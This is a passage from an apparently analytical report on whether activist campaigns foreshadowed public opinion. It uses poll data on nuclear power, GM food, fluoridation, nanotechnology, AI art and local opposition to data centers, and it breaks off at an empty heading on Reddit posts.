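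However, the two accidents differed in other ways. The emergency at Three Mile Island lasted for days, close to a state capital, and television covered it heavily. The accident also happened less than two weeks after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant. Nobody can tell how the public would have reacted to the same accident without the activists' arguments. Even if those arguments made the reaction much stronger, a forecaster in 1976 could only have said that opinion would probably turn if there was a serious accident, and would have had to guess how likely one was.

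A clear majority of Americans opposed new plants only after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* puts that majority at 62%, while the ABC News/Washington Post series puts it at 78%. Nader had joined the campaign 13 years earlier, and by 1986 protests had declined. Piazza and Perretti counted 341 anti-nuclear protests in *New York Times* reports from 1960 to 1995, with a peak in 1979.

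Protest didn't follow public opinion closely because it depended on what the utilities did. Piazza and Perretti found that protests increased after a utility canceled a reactor, because the victory encouraged activists to continue. When a utility finished a reactor, protests against nuclear power declined and activists turned to other causes. A forecaster who used the number of protests to measure public hostility would have concluded, after a cancellation, that the public was becoming more hostile.

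The public never adopted the activists' full program. After Three Mile Island, only 15% to 23% of Americans wanted to close all nuclear plants, depending on the poll. Rosa's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* reports that in March 1999, 60% opposed building more plants and 26% were in favor. But 45% supported using nuclear energy for electricity that year, down from 55% in 1989, three years after Chernobyl, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*. Many people apparently wanted to keep the existing reactors but not build more.

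Opinion has moved in both directions since then. Gallup found that support for using nuclear energy reached 62% in 2010. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Holyk and Langer (2011) reported that 64% of Americans opposed building more plants, up from 53% in 2008. In 2016, with no new disaster, a majority opposed even the use of nuclear energy, for the only time since Gallup began asking in 1994. Gallup suggests that cheap gas had given people less reason to want other sources of energy.

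Support has recovered strongly since then. In March 2026, 46% of Americans wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, the most since Gallup first asked this in 2013, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). A majority (53%) still opposed a plant in their own area, down from 63% in 2001. Pew Research Center reports that support for expanding nuclear power has risen in both parties since 2020, by 15 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans.

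### Genetically modified food in Europe

The first shipments of GM soya reached Europe from the United States in autumn 1996, and Greenpeace and other groups immediately campaigned against them. It was a bad year to introduce an unfamiliar food, because in March the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease"), after years of official assurances that British beef was safe.

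The European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys asked people in each country whether GM food was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, sorted the answers into three common patterns. Opponents thought GM food useless, risky and immoral, and did not want it encouraged. Supporters gave the opposite answers, and a third group saw the risk but supported GM food anyway. Among people who fitted one of these patterns (the "decided public"), the share of opponents rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999.

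Opponents became a majority in three years only among respondents who fit one of the patterns. About half of all respondents fit none, often because they hadn't answered every question. As a share of everyone surveyed, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while the two groups of supporters together fell from 32% to 21%, so consistent support fell more than consistent opposition grew.

The change also varied widely by country. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) gives the share of people with a decided view who supported GM food, whether or not they saw risks in it.

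| Country | 1996 (%) | 1999 (%) | 2002 (%) | 2005 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 80 | 70 | 74 | 74 |
| Italy | 61 | 49 | 40 | 54 |
| United Kingdom | 67 | 47 | 63 | 48 |
| Netherlands | 78 | 75 | 65 | 48 |
| Finland | 77 | 69 | 70 | 46 |
| Germany | 56 | 49 | 48 | 30 |
| France | 54 | 35 | 30 | 29 |
| Greece | 49 | 19 | 24 | 12 |

The smaller changes may be noise. In 2005, only half of the roughly 1,000 respondents in each country got these questions, and about half of those were "decided". Each figure for that year is therefore based on about 250 people and has a margin of sampling error of at least 6 points.

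Support fell most in Greece between 1996 and 1999. Gaskell thinks an intensive national campaign, which led to supermarket boycotts, may have caused this. But support also fell by 25 points in Belgium, where dioxin had contaminated animal feed in 1999, so a food scare may have been enough to cause most of a fall like Greece's.

In Britain, activists seem to have influenced the public partly through shops. A small supermarket chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace announced it would stop using GM ingredients. Larger chains anticipated how customers would feel and followed, mainly to protect their competitive position and not because they thought the food unsafe. In later focus groups run by Gaskell's team, people took the withdrawal as proof that they had been right to worry: "Well, that is just what we thought."

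Even among supporters of GM food in the 1999 survey, half agreed that it threatened the natural order, and 31% said they dreaded the idea of it. The early products also gave shoppers no obvious benefit to offset this unease. Gaskell considers this a major weakness, since the same Europeans strongly supported genetic tests and medicines, which had clear uses.

Activists and the public seem to have objected to GM food for different reasons. Some groups campaigned mainly on harm to the environment, but Europeans opposed GM food while being roughly neutral about GM crops, where that harm would occur. They worried that the food might be unsafe and that, without labels, they couldn't choose to avoid it. A forecaster who expected the environmental argument to persuade the public would have correctly predicted opposition, but largely by luck.

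The timing also counts against the idea that activists led the public. The share of Europeans who expected biotechnology to improve their lives fell from 50% in 1991 to 41% in 1999, but in most countries with figures for the early 1990s, optimism was already falling before the soya arrived. By 2005, the share had risen to 52%, but opposition to GM food had not fallen. That year 58% of the decided public opposed it, more than in 1999, although the European Union had gained ten members in between.

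The clearest later change is that people stopped thinking about GM food. In Eurobarometer's *Food safety* (2025), Europeans said in their own words what worried them most about food. Only 6% mentioned GM organisms or biotechnology, compared with 28% who mentioned pesticides and other chemical contaminants. The question measures how readily GM food comes to mind, so the result is weak evidence that people now approve of it. GM food is still uncommon in European shops, and someone who would refuse to buy it may not have had to think about it for years.

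### Why Americans reacted differently

In the United States, the same foods went on sale with little resistance, even though Jeremy Rifkin had started a campaign against GM food there in 1992, four years before the soya reached Europe. Gaskell and colleagues found in 2005 that Americans still considered GM food much more beneficial and less risky than Europeans did.

A popular explanation is that Europeans had lost trust in the authorities, which is plausible after BSE and may explain why opposition grew so quickly in the late 1990s. But trust in scientists and the biotechnology industry rose substantially between 1999 and 2005, while support for GM food fell in ten of the fifteen countries with figures for both years. If distrust was the original cause, support did not recover when some of that trust returned.

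Differences in news coverage are another possible explanation. European newspapers had BSE to write about, while American ones treated it mostly as foreign news. But some of the most alarming coverage of biotechnology was similar everywhere. When scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997, the same few photographs appeared around the world with similar commentary, and within a day the headlines had moved from scientific triumph to "Hitler's dream". Gutteling tested Mazur's hypothesis on European biotechnology coverage and also found no support for it.

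Regulation probably affected behavior more than attitudes. American regulators allowed most GM foods onto the market without special labels, so shoppers ate them for years without having to decide whether to. European shoppers had no labels at first either, and resented it. The European Union then introduced stricter rules on growing and labeling GM products, but Gaskell and colleagues concluded that these had done little to reduce people's anxiety.

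Canada helps test all three explanations. In 2005, Canadians held rather similar views of GM food to Europeans, but they had not been through Europe's BSE crisis in the 1990s, and their shops, like American ones, sold GM food without mandatory labels. So a public can be skeptical without having had a BSE crisis, and its skepticism doesn't necessarily keep a product off the shelves.

### Fluoridation

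Grand Rapids, Michigan, began adding fluoride to its water in 1945 to prevent tooth decay. By 1950, opponents in Stevens Point, Wisconsin, had forced a local vote and won it. Organized opposition to fluoridation is older than that to nuclear power or GM food, but it has had much less effect on national opinion. Public opposition stayed low in Mazur's data up to 1980, and supporters still outnumbered opponents in April 2026, although the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had sided with the critics by then.

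The critics have done much better in local votes. Kiss and colleagues describe a common pattern in which most people in a town accept fluoridation at first and then vote against it after a campaign. In Waterloo, Ontario, the city council defeated a motion to end fluoridation by 6 to 2 in January 2008. The majority, who supported fluoridation, then passed a motion to put the question to the public, over the objections of its opponents, and narrowly lost the vote in 2010.

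Perhaps campaigns like this one change people's minds. In the letters Waterloo's newspaper printed, arguments about health risks and personal liberty were far more common than arguments about fluoride's benefits or health authorities' support for it. Voters also couldn't rely on party loyalty to decide, because the city's elections are nonpartisan.

But opponents could also win without persuading anybody, if they were more likely to vote. In Annenberg's national survey, opponents of fluoridation were 38% of the people who took a side. According to the formula for participation skew, if people who took no side didn't vote, opponents would need to vote only 1.7 times as often as supporters to win by Waterloo's margin. Surveys of the same town before and after a campaign would show how much persuasion and turnout each contributed, but Kiss and colleagues note that surveys specifically about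 fluoridation are rare.

Fluoridation shows that election results can mislead forecasters about mass opinion. Critics have won votes for 75 years, but those wins did not signal that the country as a whole was about to agree with them.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of molecules, seemed likely to provoke a public backlash like the one against GM food. In the early 2000s, the ETC Group, a Canadian organization that had also campaigned against GM crops, called for a moratorium on it. Critics warned of toxic particles and of tiny machines that could copy themselves uncontrollably.

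In 2005, Gaskell and colleagues found no sign of a backlash against nanotechnology in Europe. Forty percent of people expected it to improve their lives and only 5% expected it to make things worse. Among people who had made up their minds, 9% opposed nanotechnology and 58% opposed GM food. The same half of the sample, with the same media and the same recent memory of BSE, answered both sets of questions, so their rejection of GM food can't have been due to a general dislike of new technology.

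The approval of nanotechnology was shallow, however. About 42% of respondents said they didn't know what effect it would have. Before answering the more detailed questions, they heard a description that listed attractive uses, such as turning seawater into drinking water, and no dangers. The description of GM food was favorable too, but most respondents had already heard of GM food and didn't need to rely on the description. There had also been no nanotechnology accident to make the critics' warnings seem real. The survey shows that opposition had not spread a few years after the warnings, but it doesn't show how the public would have reacted to a nanotechnology disaster.

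### What famous cases can and can't show

| Technology | Early opposition | Triggering event | Party division | Benefit to users | Later opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | Local from 1958, national from early 1970s | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl | In 2025, 74% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats in favor | Electricity, which other sources also provide | Majority against new plants by 1986; 61% for nuclear energy in 2025 |
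| GM food, Europe | Campaigns against soya from 1996 | BSE, arrival of soya | No figures by party; large differences by country | None that shoppers could see | More opponents in 1999 and 2005; few mention it in 2025 |
| GM food, US | National campaign from 1992 | None comparable | No figures by party | None that shoppers could see | Less worried than Europeans in 2005 |
| Fluoridation, US and Canada | Local votes from 1950 | None | Waterloo's vote was nonpartisan; Republican-led states passed the 2025 bans | Less tooth decay, which is hard to notice | Supporters outnumber opponents in surveys; frequent local defeats |
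| Nanotechnology, Europe | Calls for a moratorium in the early 2000s | None | No figures by party | Mostly future uses | 9% opponents among the decided public in 2005 |

People who write about technology controversies remember a campaign better if the public eventually joined it, so counting the cases in which the public joined the critics would not give the activists' success rate.

In a made-up example, activists warn against 100 technologies and the public turns against 10 of them. Historians later write about 8 of those 10, and about 5 of the 90 that people accepted. In those histories, the public followed the activists in 8 cases out of 13, or 62%, although the true rate was 10%. Historians were about 14 times as likely to write about a campaign if it won over the public. The arithmetic is the same as for participation skew, with remembered cases in place of posts.

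Surveys make this worse, because pollsters mostly ask about technologies that people are already arguing over. There are probably no repeated surveys for most of the forgotten campaigns. Nanotechnology is an exception. The Eurobarometer researchers included it before the public had turned against it, partly because people were calling it the next strategic technology.

The same selection happens within a single controversy. Bodega Bay and Seabrook, a New Hampshire site where police arrested more than 1,400 protesters in 1977, are well known, but Walker points out that most of the plants utilities ordered in the late 1960s met little or no opposition.

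This table does not correct the problem either, because it includes fluoridation and nanotechnology specifically to make the activists' record look worse. But a few counterexamples are enough to show that long, organized opposition does not always win over the public. Nuclear power also shows that the public can come to agree with the critics and later change its mind.

The table is much less useful for explaining why some publics turned against a technology. Its five rows differ in so many ways that almost any explanation will fit. The column on party division has too few entries to test whether people were following politicians. Benefits to users might explain why Europeans rejected GM food and accepted nanotechnology, but American shoppers benefited no more from GM food than Europeans did.

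Triggering events fit these cases best, because the public turned against a technology only where one occurred. But it is easy to find a trigger after opinion has changed. If Americans had turned against nuclear power in 1967, the Fermi accident would now be listed as the trigger. To use triggers in a forecast, someone has to specify beforehand which events would count, and also record the accidents and scandals that were not followed by a change in opinion.

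## Did the backlash against AI art foretell public opinion?

Unlike the campaigns against nuclear power and GM food, the backlash against AI art took place largely online, and pollsters asked about AI art within months. It started in the summer of 2022, when new software let anyone produce a polished picture by typing a description. On August 13, the artist R. J. Palmer posted four such pictures on Twitter and wrote, "As an artist I am extremely concerned." Later that month, an AI-generated image won first prize in a digital art contest at the Colorado State Fair, and artists accused its creator of cheating. In December, artists protested by filling ArtStation, a portfolio website, with copies of a "No AI" sign.

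In early 2023, a group of artists sued several makers of image generators for training them on artists' work without consent, and the photo agency Getty Images sued one of those companies. *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (Schomer, 2026) lists later disputes. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in mid-2025 for copying their characters. In September 2025, actors objected to Tilly Norwood, a synthetic actress whose makers were looking for an agent. The Indie Game Awards took back two prizes from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* that December because its developers had used generative AI. In February 2026, Hollywood studios threatened legal action over a Chinese video generator, Seedance 2.0.

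Arguments over particular pictures were rare in online art communities. Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*, studied 57 art communities on Reddit up to the end of 2023. The poster admitted to using AI, or a commenter suspected it, in fewer than 0.2% of image posts. Openly AI-made posts peaked in August 2022 and then became rarer. Accusations began to rise some months later, lasted longer and grew more hostile.

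The 0.2% excludes AI images that nobody noticed, and probably many that moderators deleted. It also excludes posts without an image, such as text arguments about whether to ban AI. But the accusations persisted while openly AI-made posts dwindled, so the amount of anger in these communities was a poor measure of how much AI art people were posting.

A forecaster watching the backlash in 2022 could have made at least three predictions: that the public would come to dislike AI-made art, that it would want companies to ask artists for permission and pay them, and that it would come to distrust AI in general.

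### Dislike of AI-made art

At first, most of the public did not share the artists' hostility. For *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,035 Americans from December 8 to 18, 2022, around the time of the ArtStation protest. Of these, 36% supported the development of AI art generators, 20% opposed it and 45% did neither. More people agreed (45%) than disagreed (24%) that AI-generated images can be real art. However, half thought that such images should not be allowed to compete against human art, and 23% thought they should, so most people with a view sided with the critics of the Colorado prize.

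The respondents came from opt-in panels, and about four in five had just read a tweet about AI art as part of an experiment. But the tweets pushed opinion in both directions, so they probably didn't change the overall figures much. Brewer and colleagues cite a random-sample survey by Pew Research Center from the same month, in which 46% of Americans considered AI image generation at least a minor advance for the visual arts.

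The polling company Ipsos has since tracked which words Americans pick from a list to describe creative works made with AI. Its *What The Future Creativity* (2024) gives the results of the first two polls.

| Word | 2023 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Futuristic | 29 | 23 |
| Innovative | 26 | 22 |
| Creative | 24 | 25 |
| Controversial | 23 | 34 |
| Not "real art" | 22 | 28 |
| Creepy | 18 | 21 |
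| Fake | 14 | 21 |
| Soulless | 14 | 17 |
| Cool | 14 | 10 |
| Rip-off | 7 | 10 |

Ipsos' *There's a negative trend in words we use to describe AI creations* reports that by 2025, the share who chose "not real art" had reached 35% and the share who chose "fake" 30%. Negative words still led in 2026, according to Ipsos' *Americans' views of generative AI are evolving*. These are opt-in polls of about 1,100 people, but a rise from 14% to 30% is too large to dismiss as noise. The rise in "controversial" is weaker evidence of dislike, because people can call something controversial after merely hearing others argue about it.

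People's preferences changed much less than the words they used. Ipsos' *What the Future* (2024) reports an opt-in poll of 1,119 adults in April 2024, in which 73% preferred human-made photos and illustrations and 15% preferred AI-made ones. In the summer of 2025, about two in three wanted humans to make their art, and Ipsos' *People still largely prefer humans to create content, not AI* describes little movement over time. Most Americans therefore seem to have preferred human art all along, even when "futuristic" was still the word they chose most often.

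People who prefer human art may not prefer it strongly. When respondents to the April 2024 poll had to choose, 71% said they cared whether AI had created art, film or music. When another question in the same poll allowed a neutral answer, 34% agreed that they didn't care if AI had created entertainment as long as they liked it, and only 39% disagreed.

The best single measurement comes from Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*. In June 2025, Pew asked a random sample of 5,023 adults to imagine seeing a painting they really liked and then finding out that AI had made it. 49% said they would like the painting less, and 48% said their view would not change. For a song, the figures were 38% and 58%. *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, a much smaller opt-in survey by Béchard and Kreiman, found more hostility. Of the 150 people asked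 about their favorite work of art, 62% would like it less if AI had made it without any human involvement. Part of the difference may come from the question, since people are more attached to a favorite film than to an imaginary painting.

#### Music, film and games since 2025

The entertainment data company Luminate surveyed about 2,000 Americans aged 13 and over in May 2025 and again in November and December. Judging by Luminate's description, these also seem to be opt-in samples. Schomer, who works for Luminate, subtracts the share who would be less interested in music if they knew it was AI-generated from the share who would be more interested. This net figure fell from −13 to −20 between the two surveys, and from −6 to −16 among the youngest respondents (Generations Z and Alpha).

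If the samples had been random, the margin of sampling error on such a change would be about 5 points for all respondents and 10 points for the youngest group. The overall fall was therefore probably real, but the steeper fall among the young is less certain. Young respondents also became less comfortable with every use of AI in film and television that Luminate asked about, most of all with digital performers replacing human actors. The Tilly Norwood controversy, which happened between the two surveys, may be part of the reason.

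The surveys differ on which age group dislikes AI art most. In Luminate's survey, the oldest respondents were the least interested in AI music, with a net figure of −38. In Pew Research Center's, 66% of adults under 30 said they would like a painting less if AI had made it, compared with 36% of those 65 and over, and young adults were also more negative about songs. The surveys asked different questions, and someone who doesn't want to hear AI music may not mind learning that AI wrote a song they already enjoy. But opt-in samples like Luminate's are especially unreliable for young adults, so Pew's random sample deserves more weight.

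Trust in humans using AI to make movies rose after 2025. When Ipsos (2026) asked in July whom people would trust to make movies, 56% chose humans, 34% humans using AI and 14% AI alone, up from 53%, 28% and 13% a year earlier. (People could choose more than one.) Trust in humans using AI rose more for movies than for any of the other ten tasks in the poll, so the size of the rise may be partly chance, but there is no sign of a collapse in trust. Luminate's respondents were also more comfortable than uncomfortable with AI for sound effects, visual effects, animation and dubbing.

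Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) found that 49% of adults had a negative view of businesses using AI to create advertisements and 19% had a positive view. Young adults were again the most critical.

Games are the exception. Game developers' growing hostility to generative AI and the withdrawn awards probably did not reflect what players thought. In a survey reported by The Blaze, 25% of people said they would be more interested in playing a game if they knew AI had created its characters, environments or dialogue, 20% said they would be less interested, and 44% said it would make no difference.

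The forecast that the public would dislike AI-made art was wrong in late 2022 and had become only partly right by 2024. About half the public would like a painting just as much if AI had made it, and a majority would feel the same about a song.

### Permission and payment

The public sympathized much sooner with the artists' complaint about unpaid use of their work. In the December 2022 survey, 47% of people agreed that image generators would steal human artists' styles and 51% that they would take artists' jobs, while 21% disagreed with each statement. These beliefs were almost unrelated to support for AI art, with a correlation of −0.05. Analysts should therefore treat dislike of AI art and concern for artists as separate opinions, since someone can enjoy making pictures with Midjourney and still think the company owes artists money.

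Respondents in later polls also tended to side with artists. In a Morning Consult poll of 2,244 American adults (Malay Mail, 2025) for the University of Miami's Frost School of Music, 62% said that musicians who use AI to copy another artist's voice should ask that artist for permission. During the dispute over copyright, YouGov found that most people in Britain wanted AI companies to be required to pay creators. Luminate found that people were less comfortable with AI songs in the style of a human artist than with AI-written lyrics or instrumentals, and that comfort with such imitations fell the most in 2025.

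Sympathy for artists may have little to do with AI. In a 2024 Ipsos poll that made people choose one or the other, 75% said artists were underpaid for their work and 25% said they were overpaid. Someone who already thinks artists are underpaid needs little persuading that a technology company should pay them.

The online reaction matched the direction of public opinion on permission and payment from the first surveys onward. But without a survey from before the backlash, nobody can tell whether opinion moved at all, so the match doesn't make the reaction a leading indicator. In 2022, a company could have learned from the reaction which side most people would take, but it could also have learned this from a single poll.

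### Distrust of AI in general

General concern about AI also rose after the art backlash began. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Nearly all of that rise came between December 2022, when the share was 38%, and August 2023, when it reached 52%. A forecaster who took the ArtStation protest as a warning of wider distrust would therefore have been right within nine months.

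But the forecast may have come true for other reasons. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks before the protest, and in the spring of 2023 prominent researchers publicly warned that AI could endanger humanity. Far more people heard about these events than about a dispute on a website for artists.

If anger about art had caused much of the distrust, art should be one of the uses of AI that people mind most. Pew Research Center's 2025 survey included seven situations in which people learn afterwards that AI was involved, and paintings and songs were not among those people minded most.

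| What AI was involved in | Would feel more negative (%) | View would not change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A political candidate's speech | 71 | 25 |
| A decision on a loan | 57 | 35 |
| A news article | 56 | 36 |
| A painting | 49 | 48 |
| A doctor's choice of treatment | 45 | 41 |
| Customer service | 41 | 53 |
| A song | 38 | 58 |

People associate AI more with chatbots than with pictures. When Pew Research Center asked in February 2026 what type of AI first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and 7% mentioned images or videos (*Americans and AI Topline*, 2026). The art backlash came before the rise in general distrust, but it was probably not a major cause of it.

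### Did artists change the public's mind?

Artists can influence opinion, at least briefly. Brewer and colleagues randomly divided respondents into five groups of about 200. One group saw no tweet, and each of the others saw a real tweet about AI art before answering. The researchers averaged the answers on whether people supported AI art generators, considered the images real art and would let them compete against human art. Scores ranged from 0 (strongly against AI art) to 4 (strongly in favor). The average was close to neutral.

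| Tweet | Effect on support for AI art (points) | Effect on belief that AI takes jobs and steals styles (points) |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company's founder calls AI art "real art" | +0.23 | −0.14 |
| R. J. Palmer is "extremely concerned" | −0.28 | +0.18 |
| CNN reports that artists are "furious" | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| *The New York Times* presents both sides of the Colorado dispute | −0.08 | +0.01 |

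Only the first two tweets had a statistically significant effect on support compared with seeing no tweet. Palmer's tweet lowered support by a bit more than a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a large effect for two sentences and four pictures. Some of that effect may have come from how good the pictures were, because the experiment can't separate the text from the images. The tweet about furious artists had a smaller effect, so outrage was not obviously more persuasive than worry.

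None of the tweets clearly changed beliefs about jobs and stolen styles compared with seeing no tweet, although people who saw Palmer's tweet scored 0.32 points higher on these beliefs than people who saw the founder's. (The paper's text reverses this difference, but its results table is clear.) Respondents may already have heard these arguments, or found them obvious without hearing them from artists.

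The experiment shows that artists' posts could have turned people against AI art, but it doesn't show that they did. The founder's tweet raised support almost as much as Palmer's lowered it, so the overall effect would depend on which kind of post more people saw. Respondents also answered right after reading, and the effect of a single tweet may fade within days.

#### Which of the artists' arguments got through

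If artists persuaded the public, people should have adopted the artists' reasons. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein examined which of these reasons reached the wider debate in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025). They collected 131 articles, podcasts, legal filings and other documents from the first page of Google results for searches on AI and art, excluding social media. They split the documents into 891 passages, which software grouped into 22 topics. They also turned the survey answers of 252 American artists into short statements, such as "I agree that AI art models are a threat to art workers", and placed each statement in the topic it most resembled.

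Four topics contained 95% of the artists' statements. Another 14 topics, which made up 62% of the passages, contained none. The topic closest to the artists' backlash contained 41% of their statements but only 6% of the passages. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein conclude that public debate marginalizes artists.

Some of this imbalance was inevitable because the artists had answered questions on only five subjects: whether AI is a threat, whether it is useful, who owns its output, whether companies should disclose their training data, and who should be paid. Nobody had asked them about museum exhibitions or the history of image software, so their statements were unlikely to fall under those topics.

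Ownership and disclosure took up about 7 times as large a share of the artists' statements as of the passages, while threat and usefulness took up 4.8 times as large a share. Survey statements are short and opinionated, so the researchers also compared them with sentences of a similar style from the documents. The ratios then fell to 3.2 and 1.35, respectively. (The abstract contrasts 7 with 1.4, but only the 1.4 is corrected for style.) After this correction, the media covered the fear that AI threatens artists roughly in proportion to the artists' own statements, but gave much less coverage to their demands about ownership and disclosure.

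The words people chose in the Ipsos polls fit this pattern. "Rip-off" comes closest to the complaint that AI companies took artists' work without paying, but only 7% chose it in 2023 and 10% in 2024. "Fake" and "not real art" were far more popular. Artists had also argued that AI images aren't real art, notably after the Colorado prize, so the idea may have come from them. But people can feel that a machine-made picture is fake without hearing it from an artist.

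#### A shared cause

In an interview for Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), Schomer suggests that musicians who speak out against AI could be turning their fans against it. The survey did not ask people why they had changed their minds, and the best-known recent campaigns began after net interest had fallen. Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026) reports that by September 2025, 44% of people were less interested in AI-made music and 24% were more interested. The net figure of −20 was the same in November, so the whole fall happened between May and September. The "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign began in January 2026, and artists' groups published "Say No To Suno", an open letter against a popular song generator, that February. Earlier campaigns could have contributed, including a silent album that over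 1,000 musicians released in February 2025.

Meanwhile, AI-made work was becoming much harder to avoid. In 2026, the streaming service Deezer reported that about 44% of the tracks uploaded each day were AI-generated, although they made up less than 3% of streams. Gallup found that 79% of Americans had seen advertisements in the past month that looked AI-made. Many people have now seen enough bad AI pictures to dislike them without having read an artist's complaint. Schomer also mentions young people's worries about jobs, which could turn them against AI both in art and elsewhere.

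The age pattern fits either explanation, because young adults are probably more likely than older people to follow artists online, but they also see more AI images there. To tell the explanations apart, a pollster would have to survey the same people before and after a campaign and find out which of them had seen it.

A shared cause probably explains more of the change than persuasion by artists does. Artists encountered image generators earlier than most people and had more to lose from them, so they objected first. The public was already uneasy about AI in 2021 and already preferred human-made art when Ipsos asked in 2024, and its opinion of AI-made work worsened as that work spread. If so, the artists' reaction was an early sign of the public's dislike but not its main cause, and it gave little indication of how many people would remain indifferent.

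## How opposition to data centers and to AI spread in the United States

Opposition to data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, is the best-measured recent case of the American public coming to agree with a technology's critics. Pollsters began asking about data centers while most voters still favored them, and repeated their questions as opinion turned. Polling on AI art, by contrast, began after artists had started to object.

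### Four sets of polls

The climate and energy news site Heatmap asked registered voters four times in a year whether they would support or oppose a data center near where they live. In August 2025, 43% supported one and 42% opposed it. Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026, 71% in May and 75% in August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). By then 61% were strongly opposed and only about 15% were in favor, as Alexander (2026) notes in *American opposition to AI grows*.

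Three other pollsters repeated their questions. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports a series that starts five months before Heatmap's. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compares two surveys from 2026. BTW Media reports a series that the firm Public First runs for Politico.

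| Pollster | Where the data center would be | First reading: oppose / support (%) | Latest reading: oppose / support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Near where they live | August 2025: 42 / 43 | August 2026: 75 / about 15 |
| Change Research | In their local area | March 2025: 26 / 51 | April 2026: 65 / about 25 |
| Annenberg | In their area | February–March 2026: 49 / 21 | June–July 2026: 61 / 14 |
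| Politico | Within three miles of home | January 2026: 28 / 37 | July 2026: 41 / 24 |

In all four series, opposition grew by roughly 2 to 4 points a month during 2026. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because Embold Research, which runs Heatmap's polls, is an arm of Change Research. But Annenberg and Public First are separate organizations, and they also found opposition growing at a similar pace.

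The levels of opposition that pollsters report are much further apart, partly because some pollsters offer a neutral answer. In March 2026, Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, more than opposed a nuclear plant (Gioino, 2026, *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant*). Annenberg's spring survey, which ended the same month, found only 49% opposed, but it let people say that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and about 30% did. Among the rest, 70% were opposed, almost the same as Gallup's figure.

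Neutral answer options don't explain every gap between polls. In early April 2026, Change Research found 65% opposed to a data center in their local area and 25% in support. Later that month, Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) found 44% opposed, 35% in support and 22% not sure. Offering "not sure" can reduce both support and opposition, but it can't raise support from 25% to 35%. Either the two samples contained different kinds of people or earlier parts of the questionnaires influenced the answers. Politico's low figures are also puzzling. The distance specified in its question should, if anything, have raised opposition, since Change Research found that more people opposed a data center near their own home (73%) than in their local area (65%).

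Within each polling series, the largest rise in opposition over roughly four months was about 20 points. Comparing Politico's January poll with Heatmap's May poll would suggest a rise of 43 points.

Opposition also didn't rise everywhere at the same time. In Missouri, Saint Louis University (2026) found 68% of voters opposed to a local data center, up 17 points from February. In Texas, the Texas Politics Project (2026) found 57% opposed in August, about the same as in its previous survey.

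*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) found 42 local ballot questions about data centers in eight states on November 3, 2026. The side against data centers won all of them, with a median of 77% of the vote. About three quarters of these places had voted for Trump in 2024. The places were not typical, because a town is unlikely to vote on data centers unless people there are already arguing about one. But unlike opponents of fluoridation, who also won many local votes, critics of data centers had a majority in most national surveys.

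### What came first?

Local protests against data centers began years before polls showed public opinion turning against them. A photograph in Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* (2026) shows an August 2022 rally against a new Amazon data center near Manassas, Virginia. In early 2025, most voters told Change Research that they had heard little or nothing about data centers being built in their communities. By that spring, there were already at least 142 activist groups in 24 states, according to Exponent (2025).

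That count comes from Data Center Watch, a project of a consulting firm that monitors activist groups and their organizing on social media for clients. The project's later counts appear in its *Q2 2025 Update* (2025) and in Rogelberg's *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026). It also estimates the value of projects that companies canceled or postponed amid local opposition, most recently in its *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* and *Q1 2026* (2026).

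| Time | Opposition groups | Value of blocked or delayed projects | Opposed to a local data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 142 | $64 billion up to March 2025 | 26% in March (Change Research) |
| Summer 2025 | 188 | $98 billion from April to June | 42% in August (Heatmap) |
| End of 2025 | 396 | $156 billion in the whole year | 52% in December (Change Research) |
| Spring 2026 | 833 | $130 billion from January to March | 65% in April (Change Research), 71% in May (Heatmap) |

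Activists were already organizing, and companies were already dropping or delaying projects, while supporters of data centers still outnumbered opponents. A forecaster who saw the 142 groups in the spring of 2025 and predicted wider public opposition would have been right within a year.

After that, the number of groups and mass opposition grew together. The groups were counted only once every three to six months, so nobody can tell whether they turned the public against data centers or a hostile public formed more groups. Some of the growth in the count may also come from more thorough searching by a firm that sells reports on the subject. Protesters also weren't responsible for every blocked project. Miklian looked at 24 canceled projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement. The restriction came first in eight cases, the cancellation came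 first in ten, and both came in the same month in six.

#### Posts on Reddit

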